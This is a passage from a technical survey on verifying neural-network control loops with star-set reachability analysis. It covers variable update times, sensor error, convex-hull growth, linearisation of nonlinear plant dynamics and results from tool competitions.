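In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and must stay at least 2 m from the centre of any obstacle. The original loop contained a sonar, a conventional low-level controller and a highly nonlinear formula that converts the neural network controller's outputs into commands. Star sets can't handle this combination directly, so they replaced every part of the loop except the neural network controller, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A new network with seven hidden layers of ten neurons replaces the sonar, and a second new network replaces the conversion formula. A linear model with eight state variables, fitted to simulated manoeuvres, replaces the vehicle and its low-level controller.

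The analysis computes the exact output of all three networks and then takes an interval hull of the plant's states. The linear model computes the vehicle's position from these states, and the sonar network receives only the ranges of the two position coordinates. The analysis therefore no longer tracks how the readings depend on the states.

Four scenarios gave three proofs:

- On a course that would have missed the obstacle anyway, the vehicle passed it safely after 24 s.
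- On a course towards the middle of the obstacle, it turned away in time and passed after 30 s.
- Starting within 17 m of the obstacle and heading towards it, its computed set overlapped the unsafe area after 11 s. The result was inconclusive.
- With plenty of room, it made a small early correction and never came within 12 m.

These proofs cover very small sets of starting states, with each state variable varying by only ±0.0001. They also apply to the replacement model, whose position differs from the simulated vehicle's by about 0.6 m on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider this small for a 2 m long vehicle travelling at about 1.5 m/s, but it is almost a third of the required distance, and the error may be larger at times. The analysis doesn't enlarge its sets to cover this error or the error of the network that replaces the sonar. Such errors matter much less when the margin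 is 12 m than when the requirement is barely met.

### A network that switches modes, 2023

A controller can also choose between a few modes instead of returning a continuous command. Jiang trained a small network to control a reactor's temperature by inserting one of two rods, inserting neither, or shutting the reactor down. The plant is linear in each mode, and the network chooses a mode once per time unit. The coolant has to stay between 500 and 560 °C.

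For the first ten steps, the analysis followed a single branch. Then the computed temperatures straddled a boundary between the network's decisions, and the analysis had to follow several modes at once. Within six more steps it had 38 branches, and the computed set reached both the upper and lower unsafe regions, although sampled runs of the same loop stayed safe.

Jiang gives two reasons for the inconclusive result. The first is that each choice of mode splits the set, and the plant then moves the pieces farther apart. With no rod inserted, the temperature x changes by 0.1x − 50 degrees per time unit, so it rises when it is above 500 °C and falls when it is below. The second is that the analysis gives the network a new box of temperatures and rod timers at each step, which discards any relation between the temperatures and the timers. Any unnecessary width in the box grows by about 10% per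 time unit while the mode stays the same.

### Adding the sensor error to these loops

In the braking, cruise control and underwater studies, the controllers receive readings without a separate error term. Adding a fixed ε would be simple in the first two. Each step would add one variable and two constraints for every measured quantity, and the interval hull at the end of the step would remove them. The braking car has two measured quantities, so each step would add two variables and four constraints.

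The indirect effects could be larger. A wider set of readings makes more neurons unstable, so exact splitting produces more star sets. The commands also spread out, which enlarges the next set of states. Alternatively, one can keep all the variables and compute the set at step k directly from the starting states. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this one-shot reachability. It avoids the over-approximation that an interval hull introduces at each step, but the star set then has to keep the variables for every sensor error since the start.

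## Update times and sensor errors that vary within the reachable set

With a fixed update time, the same matrices map every state in the set to its next state, and one box covers every sensor error. Neither holds when the controller chooses the update time τ from the sensed state. Control engineers call such a loop *self-triggered*, because each control computation also sets the time of the next one, and the plant runs unobserved in between. In this loop, cars at different distances hold their commands for different times and get readings of different accuracy, so a computation that moves the whole set at once has to allow for all of these times and errors.

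Suppose the car's distance is d = 50 + 10α₁ and its speed is v = 20 + 2α₂, with both predicate variables between −1 and 1. Every car brakes at 5 m/s² and holds that command for τ = 0.01d seconds. If the readings are exact, τ = 0.5 + 0.1α₁, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 s. The simple equations of motion give

d′ = d − τv = 40 + 8α₁ − α₂ − 0.2α₁α₂ and v′ = v − 5τ = 17.5 − 0.5α₁ + 2α₂.

The product α₁α₂ appears because the plant map multiplies the speed by the update time. Cars that start on the straight line α₁ = α₂ = α end up on the curve d′ = 40 + 7α − 0.2α², and no star set with linear constraints has that shape. With P(τ) = 0.1/τ, the sensor error bound also varies, from 0.25 m for the nearest cars to 0.17 m for the farthest.

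### One interval for all update times

The 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues covers plant maps of the form x′ = f(x, u) + τg(x, u), where f and g are affine. For the car, f is the old state and g is its rate of change, (−v, u). The command is linear in the reading x̂, with u = Kx̂. The update time is τ = min(rδ, T), where δ is the distance from the sensed state to the unsafe set W, r is a constant and T is a cap.

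The algorithm stores a polytope of pairs (x, u) and a separate interval [l, h] that contains every update time. Each pass has four operations.

1. Apply the plant map to the whole polytope twice, once with τ = l and once with τ = h, and take the convex hull of the two images.
2. Copy each state and enlarge the copy by a box of half-width P(l) = c/l. This is the largest error that any update time in the interval allows.
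3. Multiply the copy by K to get the commands.
4. Find the smallest and largest distances from the sensed states to W, multiply them by r and apply the cap. The results are the new l and h.

Two images are enough because the map is affine in τ. For a fixed pair (x, u), the new state moves along a line segment as τ increases from l to h. The two images contain its endpoints, so their convex hull contains the whole segment. The hull can also contain points between the l-image of one pair and the h-image of another, so it can be larger than the exact set, but it is still sound.

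Real plants usually violate this condition, even when their differential equations are linear. A car that starts at 100 m and 25 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² is at 88.1 m and 22.5 m/s after half a second. The straight line between its states at τ = 0 and τ = 1 s gives 88.75 m at that speed, which places the car about 0.6 m farther from the obstacle than it really is. Gupta and colleagues present their map as an approximation of a linear differential equation, with a constant vector for the remainder. A constant shifts every state by the same amount, so it cannot cover an error that depends on τ. A proof about the real plant would require enlarging the computed set by a bound on that error.

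Besides giving every state the largest error, the separate interval pairs each car's position with update times that apply only at other distances. Suppose one car is at 10 m and another at 90 m, both moving at 12 m/s, with τ = 0.01d and exact readings. The near car holds its command for 0.1 s and travels 1.2 m, while the far car holds its command for 0.9 s and travels 10.8 m. With the interval [0.1, 0.9], the algorithm must include the near car travelling 10.8 m, so the computed set contains a collision that never happens.

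### The results of 2024

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same two systems as their exact method for fixed update times.

| System | Step | Corners | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 1 | 6 | 2.7 × 10³ | 1.4 s |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 8 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 s |
| Two-dimensional | 3 | 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 s |
| Two-dimensional | 4 | 12 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 s |
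| Two-dimensional | 5 | 14 | 3.2 × 10²² | 21 s |
| Two-dimensional | 6 | 18 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 328 s |
| Balancing robot | 1 | 2 | 112 | 2.8 s |
| Balancing robot | 2 | 16 | 5.4 × 10⁴ | 3.1 s |
| Balancing robot | 3 | 129 | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 13 s |

If the last two-dimensional set is roughly square, it is about 18 trillion units across, which is useless for a safety proof. The running time is just as discouraging. It rises from 21 to 328 s between the fifth and sixth steps, while the number of corners only rises from 14 to 18, so something other than the final number of corners must be taking the time. (The robot's first row has the same fault as in the earlier results, since a set with two corners has no volume.)

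### How the error feeds on itself

The rule for choosing τ and the error function c/τ form a feedback loop. As the car approaches W, the update times get shorter and the errors get larger. Larger errors bring the nearest sensed state closer to W, which makes the shortest update time even shorter.

A car that rolls towards the obstacle at a constant 10 m/s shows the effect. It starts at exactly 20 m with an update time of 0.2 s, and then uses τ = 0.01 times the sensed distance, with c = 0.1 m·s. Working through the interval algorithm by hand gives these values:

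| Step | Computed distance | Error bound | Sensed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 m | 0.5 m | 17.5 to 18.5 m |
| 4 | 12.9 to 13.3 m | 0.7 m | 12.2 to 14.0 m |
| 8 | 7.9 to 9.3 m | 1.3 m | 6.7 to 10.5 m |
| 10 | 5.9 to 8.1 m | 1.9 m | 4.0 to 9.9 m |
| 11 | 4.9 to 7.7 m | 2.5 m | 2.4 to 10.2 m |
| 12 | 3.9 to 7.4 m | 4.2 m | −0.4 to 11.7 m |

At step 12, the computed set is still almost 4 m from the obstacle, but the sensed set touches W. The shortest update time is therefore zero. This makes the error bound for the next step, c/0, infinite, so the analysis can't continue.

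A more precise analysis would only postpone this. When a car at distance δ has an exact reading, the controller sets τ = rδ, so the next reading can be wrong by c/(rδ). If δ is less than √(c/r), about 3.2 m with the values above, and the car isn't moving away, that error is at least as large as the remaining distance, and the next reading can be inside W. The controller then outputs an update time of zero, for which c/τ is undefined. The control loop causes this problem, so it occurs whichever format stores the sets.

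The rule can also cause the analysis to miss a crash. Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s towards an obstacle 100 m away, never brakes and gets exact readings. With r = 0.01, each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so after 30 steps the car is still 1.8 cm from the obstacle. The crash happens after four seconds, but any finite number of steps takes less time than that. The bounded safety problem counts steps, so the answer is "safe" for every k.

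A lower limit on τ fixes both problems, and it is realistic because perception programs have a minimum running time. With a limit of 0.05 s, the error never exceeds 2 m for c = 0.1, and 30 steps always cover at least 1.5 s. The analysis would then cover enough time to include the car's collision with the obstacle in the last example.

### What the published volumes suggest

The feedback between distance and error can explain some of the growth in the two-dimensional results, but probably not most of it. The area grows by a factor of 12 million from the first step to the second. The factor is then about 9,970 for one step and 9,950 for each of the next three. If the feedback were causing runaway growth in the sensor error, the factor would keep rising. Repeatedly applying one linear map produces a steady factor, and the simplest explanation is that the longest update time had reached its cap.

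Long update times can make a loop unstable even if the controller works well with short ones. For example, suppose a plant with one coordinate follows x′ = x + τu, with the controller u = −x̂. With exact readings and τ = 1, the state reaches zero in one step. With τ = 3, the correction lasts too long and the state becomes −2x, so its distance from zero doubles at every step. An exact method for computing reachable sets would show the same growth.

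The over-approximation that Gupta and colleagues blame may explain the early jump, which could have added states to the set that the loop never reaches. The plant and controller would then spread those states apart even if no more precision were lost. The paper doesn't list the matrices, the cap or the position of W for this example, so readers can't separate the two effects.

### A distance that is too long

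The algorithm's soundness proof assumes exact distances to W, but the implementation approximates the smallest distance between the sensed set and W by the smallest distance between their corners, which can be much larger. Suppose W is a thin wall from (0, −10) to (0, 10) and the sensed state is the point (1, 0). The nearest point of the wall is 1 unit away, but both its corners are 10.05 units away.

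This distance determines l, so overestimating it makes l too large. If l is ten times too large, the error bound c/l is ten times too small, and the analysis omits short update times that the controller actually chooses. The computed set can then leave out reachable states, so the method as implemented is unsound. The approximation for the largest distance can also be too large, but that only makes the interval of update times wider than necessary.

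Whether this affected the published runs depends on the shape and position of W. A small W far from the sensed states causes little error, while a long wall close to them causes a lot.

If the star set is c + Vα with Aα ≤ b and W is a polytope, a linear program can find the smallest t for which some state in the star set and some point of W differ by at most t in every coordinate. This t is never larger than the Euclidean distance between the two sets, so using it to compute l is sound. It can be smaller by a factor of up to √n, which is about 1.41 in two dimensions, but for the wall it is 1, the correct value. A quadratic program gives the Euclidean distance exactly but takes somewhat more computation.

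### The star-set method of 2025

Gupta and Prabhakar replaced lists of corners with star sets in *Star-Set Based Efficient Reachable Set Computation* (*ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*). According to the abstract, their method moves star sets forward through the loop using the usual efficient operations and a new convex hull construction. They also analyse how much space the star sets take up as the computation proceeds. Experiments on several types of plant, controller and sensor showed a "significant improvement" over methods that store corners, but the abstract gives no numbers and does not describe the convex hull construction. The full text is due to become free to read on 30 November 2026.

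The standard construction shows why a new one would be worth having. It starts from the fact that every point in the convex hull of two convex sets has the form λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with x₁ in one set, x₂ in the other and λ between 0 and 1. If the sets are c₁ + V₁α with A₁α ≤ b₁ and c₂ + V₂β with A₂β ≤ b₂, such a point is

λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂ + V₁(λα) + V₂((1 − λ)β).

The products λα and (1 − λ)β are not linear, but renaming them removes the problem. Let α′ = λα and β′ = (1 − λ)β, and multiply each list of constraints by the same factor. The hull is then the star set

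x = c₂ + λ(c₁ − c₂) + V₁α′ + V₂β′, with A₁α′ ≤ λb₁, A₂β′ ≤ (1 − λ)b₂ and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

This star set has predicate variables α′, β′ and λ, and all its constraints are linear in them. If both original sets are bounded and non-empty, the star set is exactly their convex hull. At λ = 0, for example, the constraints force α′ to be zero, which leaves only points of the second set.

For the intervals [0, 1] and [3, 4], the original star sets are α with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and 3 + β with 0 ≤ β ≤ 1. The hull is

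x = 3(1 − λ) + α′ + β′, with 0 ≤ α′ ≤ λ and 0 ≤ β′ ≤ 1 − λ.

The lowest value of x is 0, at λ = 1 with α′ = 0. Since α′ + β′ is at most 1, x is at most 4, which it reaches at λ = 0 with β′ = 1. Setting λ = 0.5 and α′ = β′ = 0.25 gives x = 2, which is in neither interval. So the star set correctly describes [0, 4], but it uses three variables and six constraints for an interval that needs only one variable and two constraints.

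This overhead becomes serious when the analysis takes a hull at every step. Both images under the plant map have m variables, like the original set, so their hull has 2m + 1. If the sensor error then adds two more, each step increases the count from m to 2m + 3. A star set that starts with two variables has seven after one step, 17 after two and 5,117 after ten, by which time the number of constraints has grown from four to 10,234. These figures exclude any variables added for unstable neurons, which the next hull would also double.

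The number of variables grows faster with constrained zonotopes. Raghuraman and Koeln's method for computing the convex hull of two constrained zonotopes with n₁ and n₂ variables produces one with 3(n₁ + n₂) + 1. Because every variable must lie between −1 and 1, a condition such as −λ ≤ α′ ≤ λ needs two slack variables and two equations. In the same ten steps, two variables would grow to about 157 million.

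Most of this growth is unnecessary for an anytime loop. The general construction copies every variable because it has to handle two unrelated sets. Here, both sets are images of the same states and commands, so the second copy takes up memory and allows combinations that the loop never produces, such as the l-image of one state with the h-image of another.

### Enclosing the variation in a box

A method that needs less computation advances every state by the midpoint of the update-time interval, then adds a box to cover the variation. For the cars between 40 and 60 m, the midpoint is 0.5 s and the update time differs from it by at most 0.1 s. At the highest speed of 22 m/s, this difference changes the distance by at most 2.2 m, and braking at 5 m/s² changes the speed by at most 0.5 m/s over the same time. Taking the Minkowski sum with a box of these half-widths adds two variables and four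 constraints to the star set.

Each step adds four variables, including the two for the sensor error. After ten steps, a star set that started with two variables has 42, instead of 5,117, and 84 constraints. Both counts grow linearly rather than doubling at each step.

The box treats the shifts in distance and speed as independent, so it allows a car to travel as far as it would in 0.6 s while braking for only 0.4 s. The extra error is small for these cars. The hull of the two images has an area of 118 m²/s, and the enclosure with the box has an area of 124 m²/s.

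Both are far larger than the exact image, whose area is 62. The main cause is the interval [0.4, 0.6], which does not preserve the fact that the nearest cars have the shortest update times. A better convex hull would not recover this information, because it is lost before the hull is computed.

### Keeping the update time among the predicate variables

Star sets can avoid most of this loss. In NNV, Tran and colleagues use shared predicate variables to keep commands linked to states, and an analysis can write the update time in the same variables. In the example, the update time is τ = 0.5 + 0.1α₁. If the reading has an error e, then τ = 0.01(d + e), which is still linear in the predicate variables because e is one of them.

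The product τg(x, u) can be rearranged around the middle values τ̄ and ḡ:

τg = τ̄g + (τ − τ̄)ḡ + (τ − τ̄)(g − ḡ).

The first two terms are linear in the predicate variables, so they fit into the star set without new variables. Only the last term needs a box, whose half-width is at most the product of half the range of τ and half the range of g. For the distance of the cars, this bound is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 m, which matches the term 0.2α₁α₂ at the start of this section. For the speed, the bound is zero because every car brakes equally hard.

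| Method | New distance | Area of the set | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact image | 31.2 to 49.2 m | 62 | – | – |
| Update time linked to the state | 30.8 to 49.2 m | 64 | 3 | 6 |
| Convex hull of two images | 26.8 to 52.8 m | 118 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle update time and box | 26.8 to 53.2 m | 124 | 4 | 8 |

The linked version is the most precise of the three approximations and also the smallest. In two dimensions, if every coordinate needs a box for its product term, each step adds two variables for the box and two for the sensor error, so ten steps again lead to at most 42 variables.

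The error bound can vary with the state in the same way. The curve c/τ is convex, so between l and h it lies below the straight line that joins its ends. For c = 0.1 and update times from 0.4 to 0.6 s, that line gives the constraint

|e| ≤ 0.208 − 0.042α₁.

The bound is correct for the nearest cars, at 0.25 m, and for the farthest, at 0.167 m. In the middle it is 0.208 m instead of 0.2 m. Each error variable still needs only two constraints, as with a fixed bound. The same method also works for an error function that includes the car's movement, c/τ + vτ, because that is convex too. A step function isn't convex, so the line has to lie above all of its steps.

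The method requires a linear expression for τ. If a neural network outputs τ directly, the star-set analysis of the network provides one, with extra variables for any unstable neurons. With the rule min(rδ, T), the cap acts like one more ReLU, since min(rδ, T) = T − max(0, T − rδ). The distance δ is linear in the state for a flat wall that extends far enough in every direction. For other shapes it is a curved function, and the analysis has to enclose it between linear functions.

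A wide range of update times also weakens the method. For the cars at 10 and 90 m, the straight line gives an error of 0.56 m at τ = 0.5 s, whereas c/τ is 0.2 m. Splitting the star set by update time makes the lines and boxes fit better but leaves more star sets to carry into the next step.

### Why more frequent control can be harder to verify

In the rolling car analysis, short update times caused trouble by making the sensor less accurate, but they can cause trouble even when the sensor error is fixed. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyses an aircraft that steers along a taxiway at 5 m/s. Its state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The controller works from images taken by a camera on the wing. For the analysis, a generative network produces these images from the state, so the image generator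 and the controller together form one network with seven layers.

The analysis divides the two-dimensional state space into 128 × 128 cells and determines from which cells the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway. More frequent control usually improves performance, but it reduced the share of cells that the analysis could prove safe:

| Control frequency | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
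| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |

The cause is the rounding at the end of each step. The analysis marks every cell that the computed set touches, and the next step starts from all the states in those cells. The positions in the study span at least 20 m, so each cell is at least 0.16 m wide. At 100 Hz, the aircraft moves at most 5 cm per step, but if it can cross into the next cell by even a millimetre, the next step must include states on that cell's far side. The computed position can therefore drift by a whole cell per step, or about 16 m per second, which is about three times the aircraft's top speed. At 1 Hz, the rounding happens only once a second.

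ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues credit the discovery of this effect to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), who studied the same aircraft in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Cai, Fan and Bak distinguish the error within a single step, which arises when an analysis ignores how the command depends on the state, from the error that rounding adds over many steps. To reduce the single-step error, they analyse the controller and the plant together, in one version with star sets. To reduce the rounding error, they join several control steps into one larger network, so that rounding happens less often. The older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system with images 24 times as large, the older method could not prove any state safe, while their method made a set-based analysis possible.

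Joining steps produces a network that contains a copy of the image generator, the controller and the plant for every step, so the network soon becomes too large for even the best verifiers. The star-set version also needs a moderately sized network whose only activation functions are ReLUs.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead assumed that the controller acts continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear function plus a margin for its error, then used a standard reachability tool on the resulting differential equations. The number of roundings no longer depended on the control frequency, and the share of cells found safe rose to 84%. However, they estimated the margins from sampled states. When they checked the margins with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, they got no result for about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. Most of the other checks succeeded, but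 a few found outputs about 5% beyond the margin. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the share of cells found safe to 83% and left most cells unchecked, so neither percentage is proven.

A star-set analysis can also lose precision at every step, even though it uses no grid. More frequent control increases the total loss whenever the loss per step doesn't shrink with the update time. The box for the product term does shrink. Halving all update times halves their range and the width of the box, so twice as many steps add about the same total. Replacing the star set with its interval hull is more like rounding to grid cells, because it discards the relations between the coordinates however short the step is.

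Distance-based update times make the steps shortest next to W, where the set has the least room to grow. Neither study includes measurements like the aircraft's for a loop whose update time changes as it runs, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave variable control frequencies to future work.

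## Carrying star sets through nonlinear plant dynamics

When update times vary, the plant map multiplies them by the state, and the analysis encloses that product in a box. Most real plants are also nonlinear in their own right. One example is an upright pendulum with a motor at its pivot, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, use as a test problem in a yearly comparison of tools for neural network control loops. With their values for mass, length and gravity, its equations of motion are

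θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity, and T is the torque, which the controller holds for 0.05 s at a time.

Suppose the pendulum is at rest at an angle θ between −1 and 1, and the torque is zero. After a short time τ, its velocity is about 2τ sin θ. The starting states form a line segment, which is a star set with one predicate variable. The new states lie on a piece of a sine curve, which no star set with linear constraints can represent exactly. An analysis that uses star sets must therefore enclose the curve in a larger set.

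### Linearising and adding a box

*Conservative linearisation* replaces the nonlinear function with a linear one and adds a box large enough to cover the error. For a star set of states and commands, one step works as follows.

1. Find the range of every quantity that enters the equations nonlinearly, with two linear programs each.
2. Linearise the plant map at the middle of these ranges. The star set's own centre c may be a poor choice, because it can lie outside the set.
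3. Apply the linearised map to the star set. This is an ordinary affine map, so it is exact and adds no variables.
4. Bound the difference between the plant map and its linearisation, called the *remainder*, and add a box of that size. Each coordinate with a nonlinear equation needs one new variable and two constraints.

The bound in the last step usually comes from Lagrange's form of Taylor's theorem. If x differs from the linearisation point by at most r, and the second derivative of f is at most M in size over that range, the remainder is at most ½Mr² in size. With several variables, the bound is ½ΣMⱼₖrⱼrₖ, where Mⱼₖ bounds the size of the second derivative with respect to variables j and k.

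The linearisation of sin θ at θ = 0 is θ. On [−0.5, 0.5], the second derivative is at most sin 0.5 = 0.479 in size, so the remainder is at most ½ × 0.479 × 0.25 = 0.060. On [−1, 1], the same calculation gives 0.42, so doubling the range makes the bound seven times as large. The factor is closer to four for functions whose second derivative is roughly constant, but the second derivative of sin θ is zero at θ = 0 and its maximum size grows with the range.

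These bounds are quite loose, since the largest true difference between θ and sin θ is 0.021 on the smaller range and 0.159 on the larger one. A line flatter than the tangent at zero also fits better. On [−1, 1], the sine stays within 0.039 of the line 0.881θ, which shrinks the box by a factor of almost eleven. The upper and lower limits are then parallel lines, the same tangents used to analyze smooth activation functions when the input range includes zero.

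### How sensor error enlarges the remainder

In a closed loop, a larger sensor error widens the range of possible commands, which enlarges the next set of states. The next linearisation then covers a larger region, so its remainder grows and enlarges the set after that.

A plant with one coordinate, x′ = sin x + u, shows how far this can go. The controller is u = −0.5x̂, where the reading x̂ is off by at most ε. Linearising at zero gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e + r, where e is the sensor error and r is the remainder. If the states range over ±w, with w below π/2, the next set has a half-width of

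0.5w + 0.5ε + ½w² sin w.

Starting from ±0.5, the analysis gives:

| Step | Computed set, ε = 0.1 | Computed set, ε = 0.5 | Remainder bound, ε = 0.5 | True set, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.36 | ±0.56 | 0.06 | ±0.48 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.61 | 0.08 | ±0.47 |
| 4 | ±0.15 | ±0.72 | 0.14 | ±0.47 |
| 6 | ±0.11 | ±0.85 | 0.21 | ±0.47 |
| 8 | ±0.10 | ±1.09 | 0.37 | ±0.47 |
| 10 | ±0.10 | ±1.77 | 0.86 | ±0.47 |

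With the more accurate sensor, the set shrinks and the remainder soon becomes negligible. The set computed with the less accurate sensor never stops growing, even though the true state stays within the starting range. The controller shrinks the set faster than the remainder enlarges it only when ε is below about 0.40.

The loose bound causes this runaway growth. If the analysis encloses the sine between two parallel lines at each step, the computed set for ε = 0.5 settles at about ±0.48. So whether a proof succeeds can depend on how tightly the analysis bounds the remainder.

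### Linearising a differential equation

For plants in continuous time, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a version that replaces ẋ = f(x) with ẋ ∈ Ax + U near the current states. The matrix A comes from the linearisation, and the set U covers the remainder. This relation is called a *differential inclusion* because it allows a set of velocities at each state. The analysis moves the states forward under the inclusion until they are about to leave the region where U is valid, then linearises again. Althoff, El-Guindy and colleagues, in *Report on Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Compositional Verification*, also use polynomial inclusions, which follow curved dynamics more closely.

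U has to be valid for every state the plant visits during the step, but those states depend on U. One way to resolve this circularity is to guess a region somewhat larger than the current set, bound the remainder over it, and compute the motion. If all the computed states stay inside the region, the guess was valid. Otherwise, the analysis enlarges the region or shortens the step and repeats the computation.

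### Converting to a zonotope and back

Researchers had tools for nonlinear differential equations before neural network controllers became common. For nonlinear plants, NNV uses one of these tools, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis called CORA. NNV propagates the states through the controller as star sets, and CORA propagates them through the plant as zonotopes. NNV analysed the cruise control loop with friction this way. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that combining existing tools makes soundness easy to prove and takes advantage of well-engineered software.

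The conversion from star set to zonotope is where this approach loses precision. A zonotope's variables range freely over a box, so it can't store a constraint that links several of them. There are two simple ways to enclose a star set:

- Bound each predicate variable with two linear programs and drop all the other constraints. This preserves the centre and the basis vectors, so it also preserves the linear relations between coordinates.
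- Take the interval hull, which discards the relations between coordinates as well.

In the earlier example, the star set for cars within 71 m is a triangle with corners (71 m, 20 m/s), (70 m, 21 m/s) and (71 m, 21 m/s). Bounding the predicate variables gives a parallelogram with the extra corner (72 m, 20 m/s), and the interval hull gives a rectangle with the extra corner (70 m, 20 m/s). Both have twice the area of the triangle. The parallelogram also again includes cars beyond 71 m. If the analysis cut the set at 71 m because the controller treats closer cars differently, it now applies the close-range command to some cars farther away as well.

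The conversion also drops the triangle constraints that link each unstable neuron's output to its input. Converting back is trivial because every zonotope is a star set, but it doesn't restore the lost constraints. If the new star set has new predicate variables, a point in it no longer identifies the starting state that led there. Finding a failure then requires simulation or a separate search.

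The loss is most serious if the analysis converts the states and commands separately, because this breaks the link between them. In their 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues claim to preserve this link only for linear plants, and NNV offers only over-approximate analysis for nonlinear ones. According to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), the combination of NNV and CORA loses dependencies when it switches between set representations.

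The current version still has the same basic design. In NNV's *Control Systems* tutorial, CORA computes the reachable sets of a nonlinear plant by Taylor expansion and zonotope propagation. In NNV's *Neural ODEs* tutorial, which covers networks defined by differential equations, the computation starts from a star set, uses CORA's linearisation algorithm, and returns star sets at every time step. The user chooses the order of the Taylor expansion, typically 4 to 6, and a limit on the complexity of the zonotopes, typically 20 to 50. Higher values give more precision but require more computation. None of these settings controls the relation between state and command, so they are not evidence that newer versions preserve it.

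The analysis could avoid this loss and still use zonotopes if it put the state and the command into one vector (x, u). It would then convert the combined star set by bounding its predicate variables. The command is constant during the step, so its equation is u̇ = 0. The resulting zonotope has more dimensions and loses any constraints that involve several predicate variables, but it preserves the rest of the relation between states and commands. The equation u̇ = 0 also excludes commands that change during the step, which an analysis may allow if it treats u as an uncertain input.

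### Enclosing the dynamics in straight pieces

A third approach bounds the nonlinear function with several straight lines, much as the triangle bounds a ReLU. The analysis adds a predicate variable s for sin θ and constrains it with linear inequalities in θ. This requires no conversion and keeps all the earlier constraints.

On [0, 1] the sine is concave, so it lies above its secant, 0.841θ, and below all its tangents. The tangent parallel to the secant is 0.841θ + 0.060, so s is always within a strip 0.060 high. On [−1, 0] the sine is convex, and the secant and tangent swap roles. An analysis that uses both halves has to cut the star set at θ = 0 and continue with two star sets. More cuts make the strips thinner:

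| Enclosure of sin θ on [−1, 1] | Pieces | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 0 with the Lagrange bound | 1 | 0.84 |
| Tangent at 0 with the true error | 1 | 0.32 |
| Two parallel lines | 1 | 0.078 |
| Secant and tangent, cut at 0 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Secant and tangent, cut at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 4 | 0.021 |

Choosing better lines gives most of the improvement and adds no cases. Cutting the range once then removes less than a quarter of the remaining height. Cutting it into four pieces makes the enclosure much tighter, but a star set that covers the whole range becomes four star sets in one step. If every star set spreads over the whole range again at each step, there are 4ᵏ after k steps.

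Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, build such bounds automatically. They break a function of several variables into one-variable functions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each one-variable function, they place the breakpoints to minimize the area between the lines and the curve. A mixed-integer solver then searches the resulting cases without constructing a separate set for each. Their method covers discrete-time plants.

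A product of two varying quantities needs its own enclosure. In the competition's model of a small vehicle, for example, the horizontal velocity is v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ is the heading. A star-set analysis can first enclose cos θ between lines and then enclose its product with v using a linear part and a box, as it does for the product of update time and velocity.

### Splitting the domain

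All three approaches are more precise on smaller sets, so an analysis can divide the set and process each part separately. Each cut takes little computation, but halving every coordinate of an n-dimensional set produces up to 2ⁿ parts, and halving every coordinate again produces up to 4ⁿ. These limits are 4 and 16 for the pendulum, and 4,096 and about 17 million for a drone with 12 state variables.

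Splitting the starting set once takes much less computation than splitting at every step, because the number of parts stays fixed. Splitting only the coordinates that affect the linearisation error also keeps the number of parts down. The pendulum's only nonlinear term depends on θ, so halving the range of θ produces two parts and makes the remainder at least four times smaller. Halving the range of ω as well would produce four parts without improving that step's linearisation.

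In the 2025 competition, the pendulum started at an angle between 1 and 1.175 rad, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 rad/s. The angle had to stay between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 to 1 s. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV proved this in 99 s after dividing the starting set into 1,400 cells (35 × 40), each 0.005 wide in both coordinates. JuliaReach, which uses other set representations, needed 12 boxes and took 11 s.

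The need for so many cells more likely comes from the torque, which the equation multiplies by 8, than from the sine. When the sine is linearised at the middle of the starting range, its remainder is at most 0.0035 over the whole undivided set, which changes the velocity by less than 0.0004 rad/s over one control period. If an analysis loses the relation between state and torque, however, it adds the full range of torques to every state. Halving each side of a cell only halves this error, whereas it reduces the sine's remainder to a quarter, so removing the error by splitting takes many more cells.

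The drone in the same competition offers similar evidence. Only six of its 12 state variables start with a range of possible values. CROWN-Reach, another of the tools, split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts by dividing each of the three position coordinates into eight and one velocity into two, and it took almost an hour. The positions don't appear on the right-hand side of the equations of motion and affect the drone's movement only through the network's commands, so dividing them helps mainly by narrowing the range of commands in each part.

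### Between the samples

The computation so far gives the states only at the end of each update time, so the car could cross a narrow unsafe strip undetected between two checks. Shorter steps make this less likely but do not rule it out.

A *flowpipe* is a set, or a sequence of sets, that contains every state the plant passes through during a time interval. To build one for a short step of length τ, we can take the convex hull of the first and last sets, which contains the straight line from each starting state to its final state. The real path is curved, so we also enlarge the hull by a box to cover the deviation from that line. If the second derivative of a coordinate never exceeds M in magnitude during the step, the path stays within τ²M/8 of the straight line in that coordinate. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², this bound is 0.04 × 5/8 = 0.025 m for a step of 0.2 s and 0.625 m for a step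 of 1 s.

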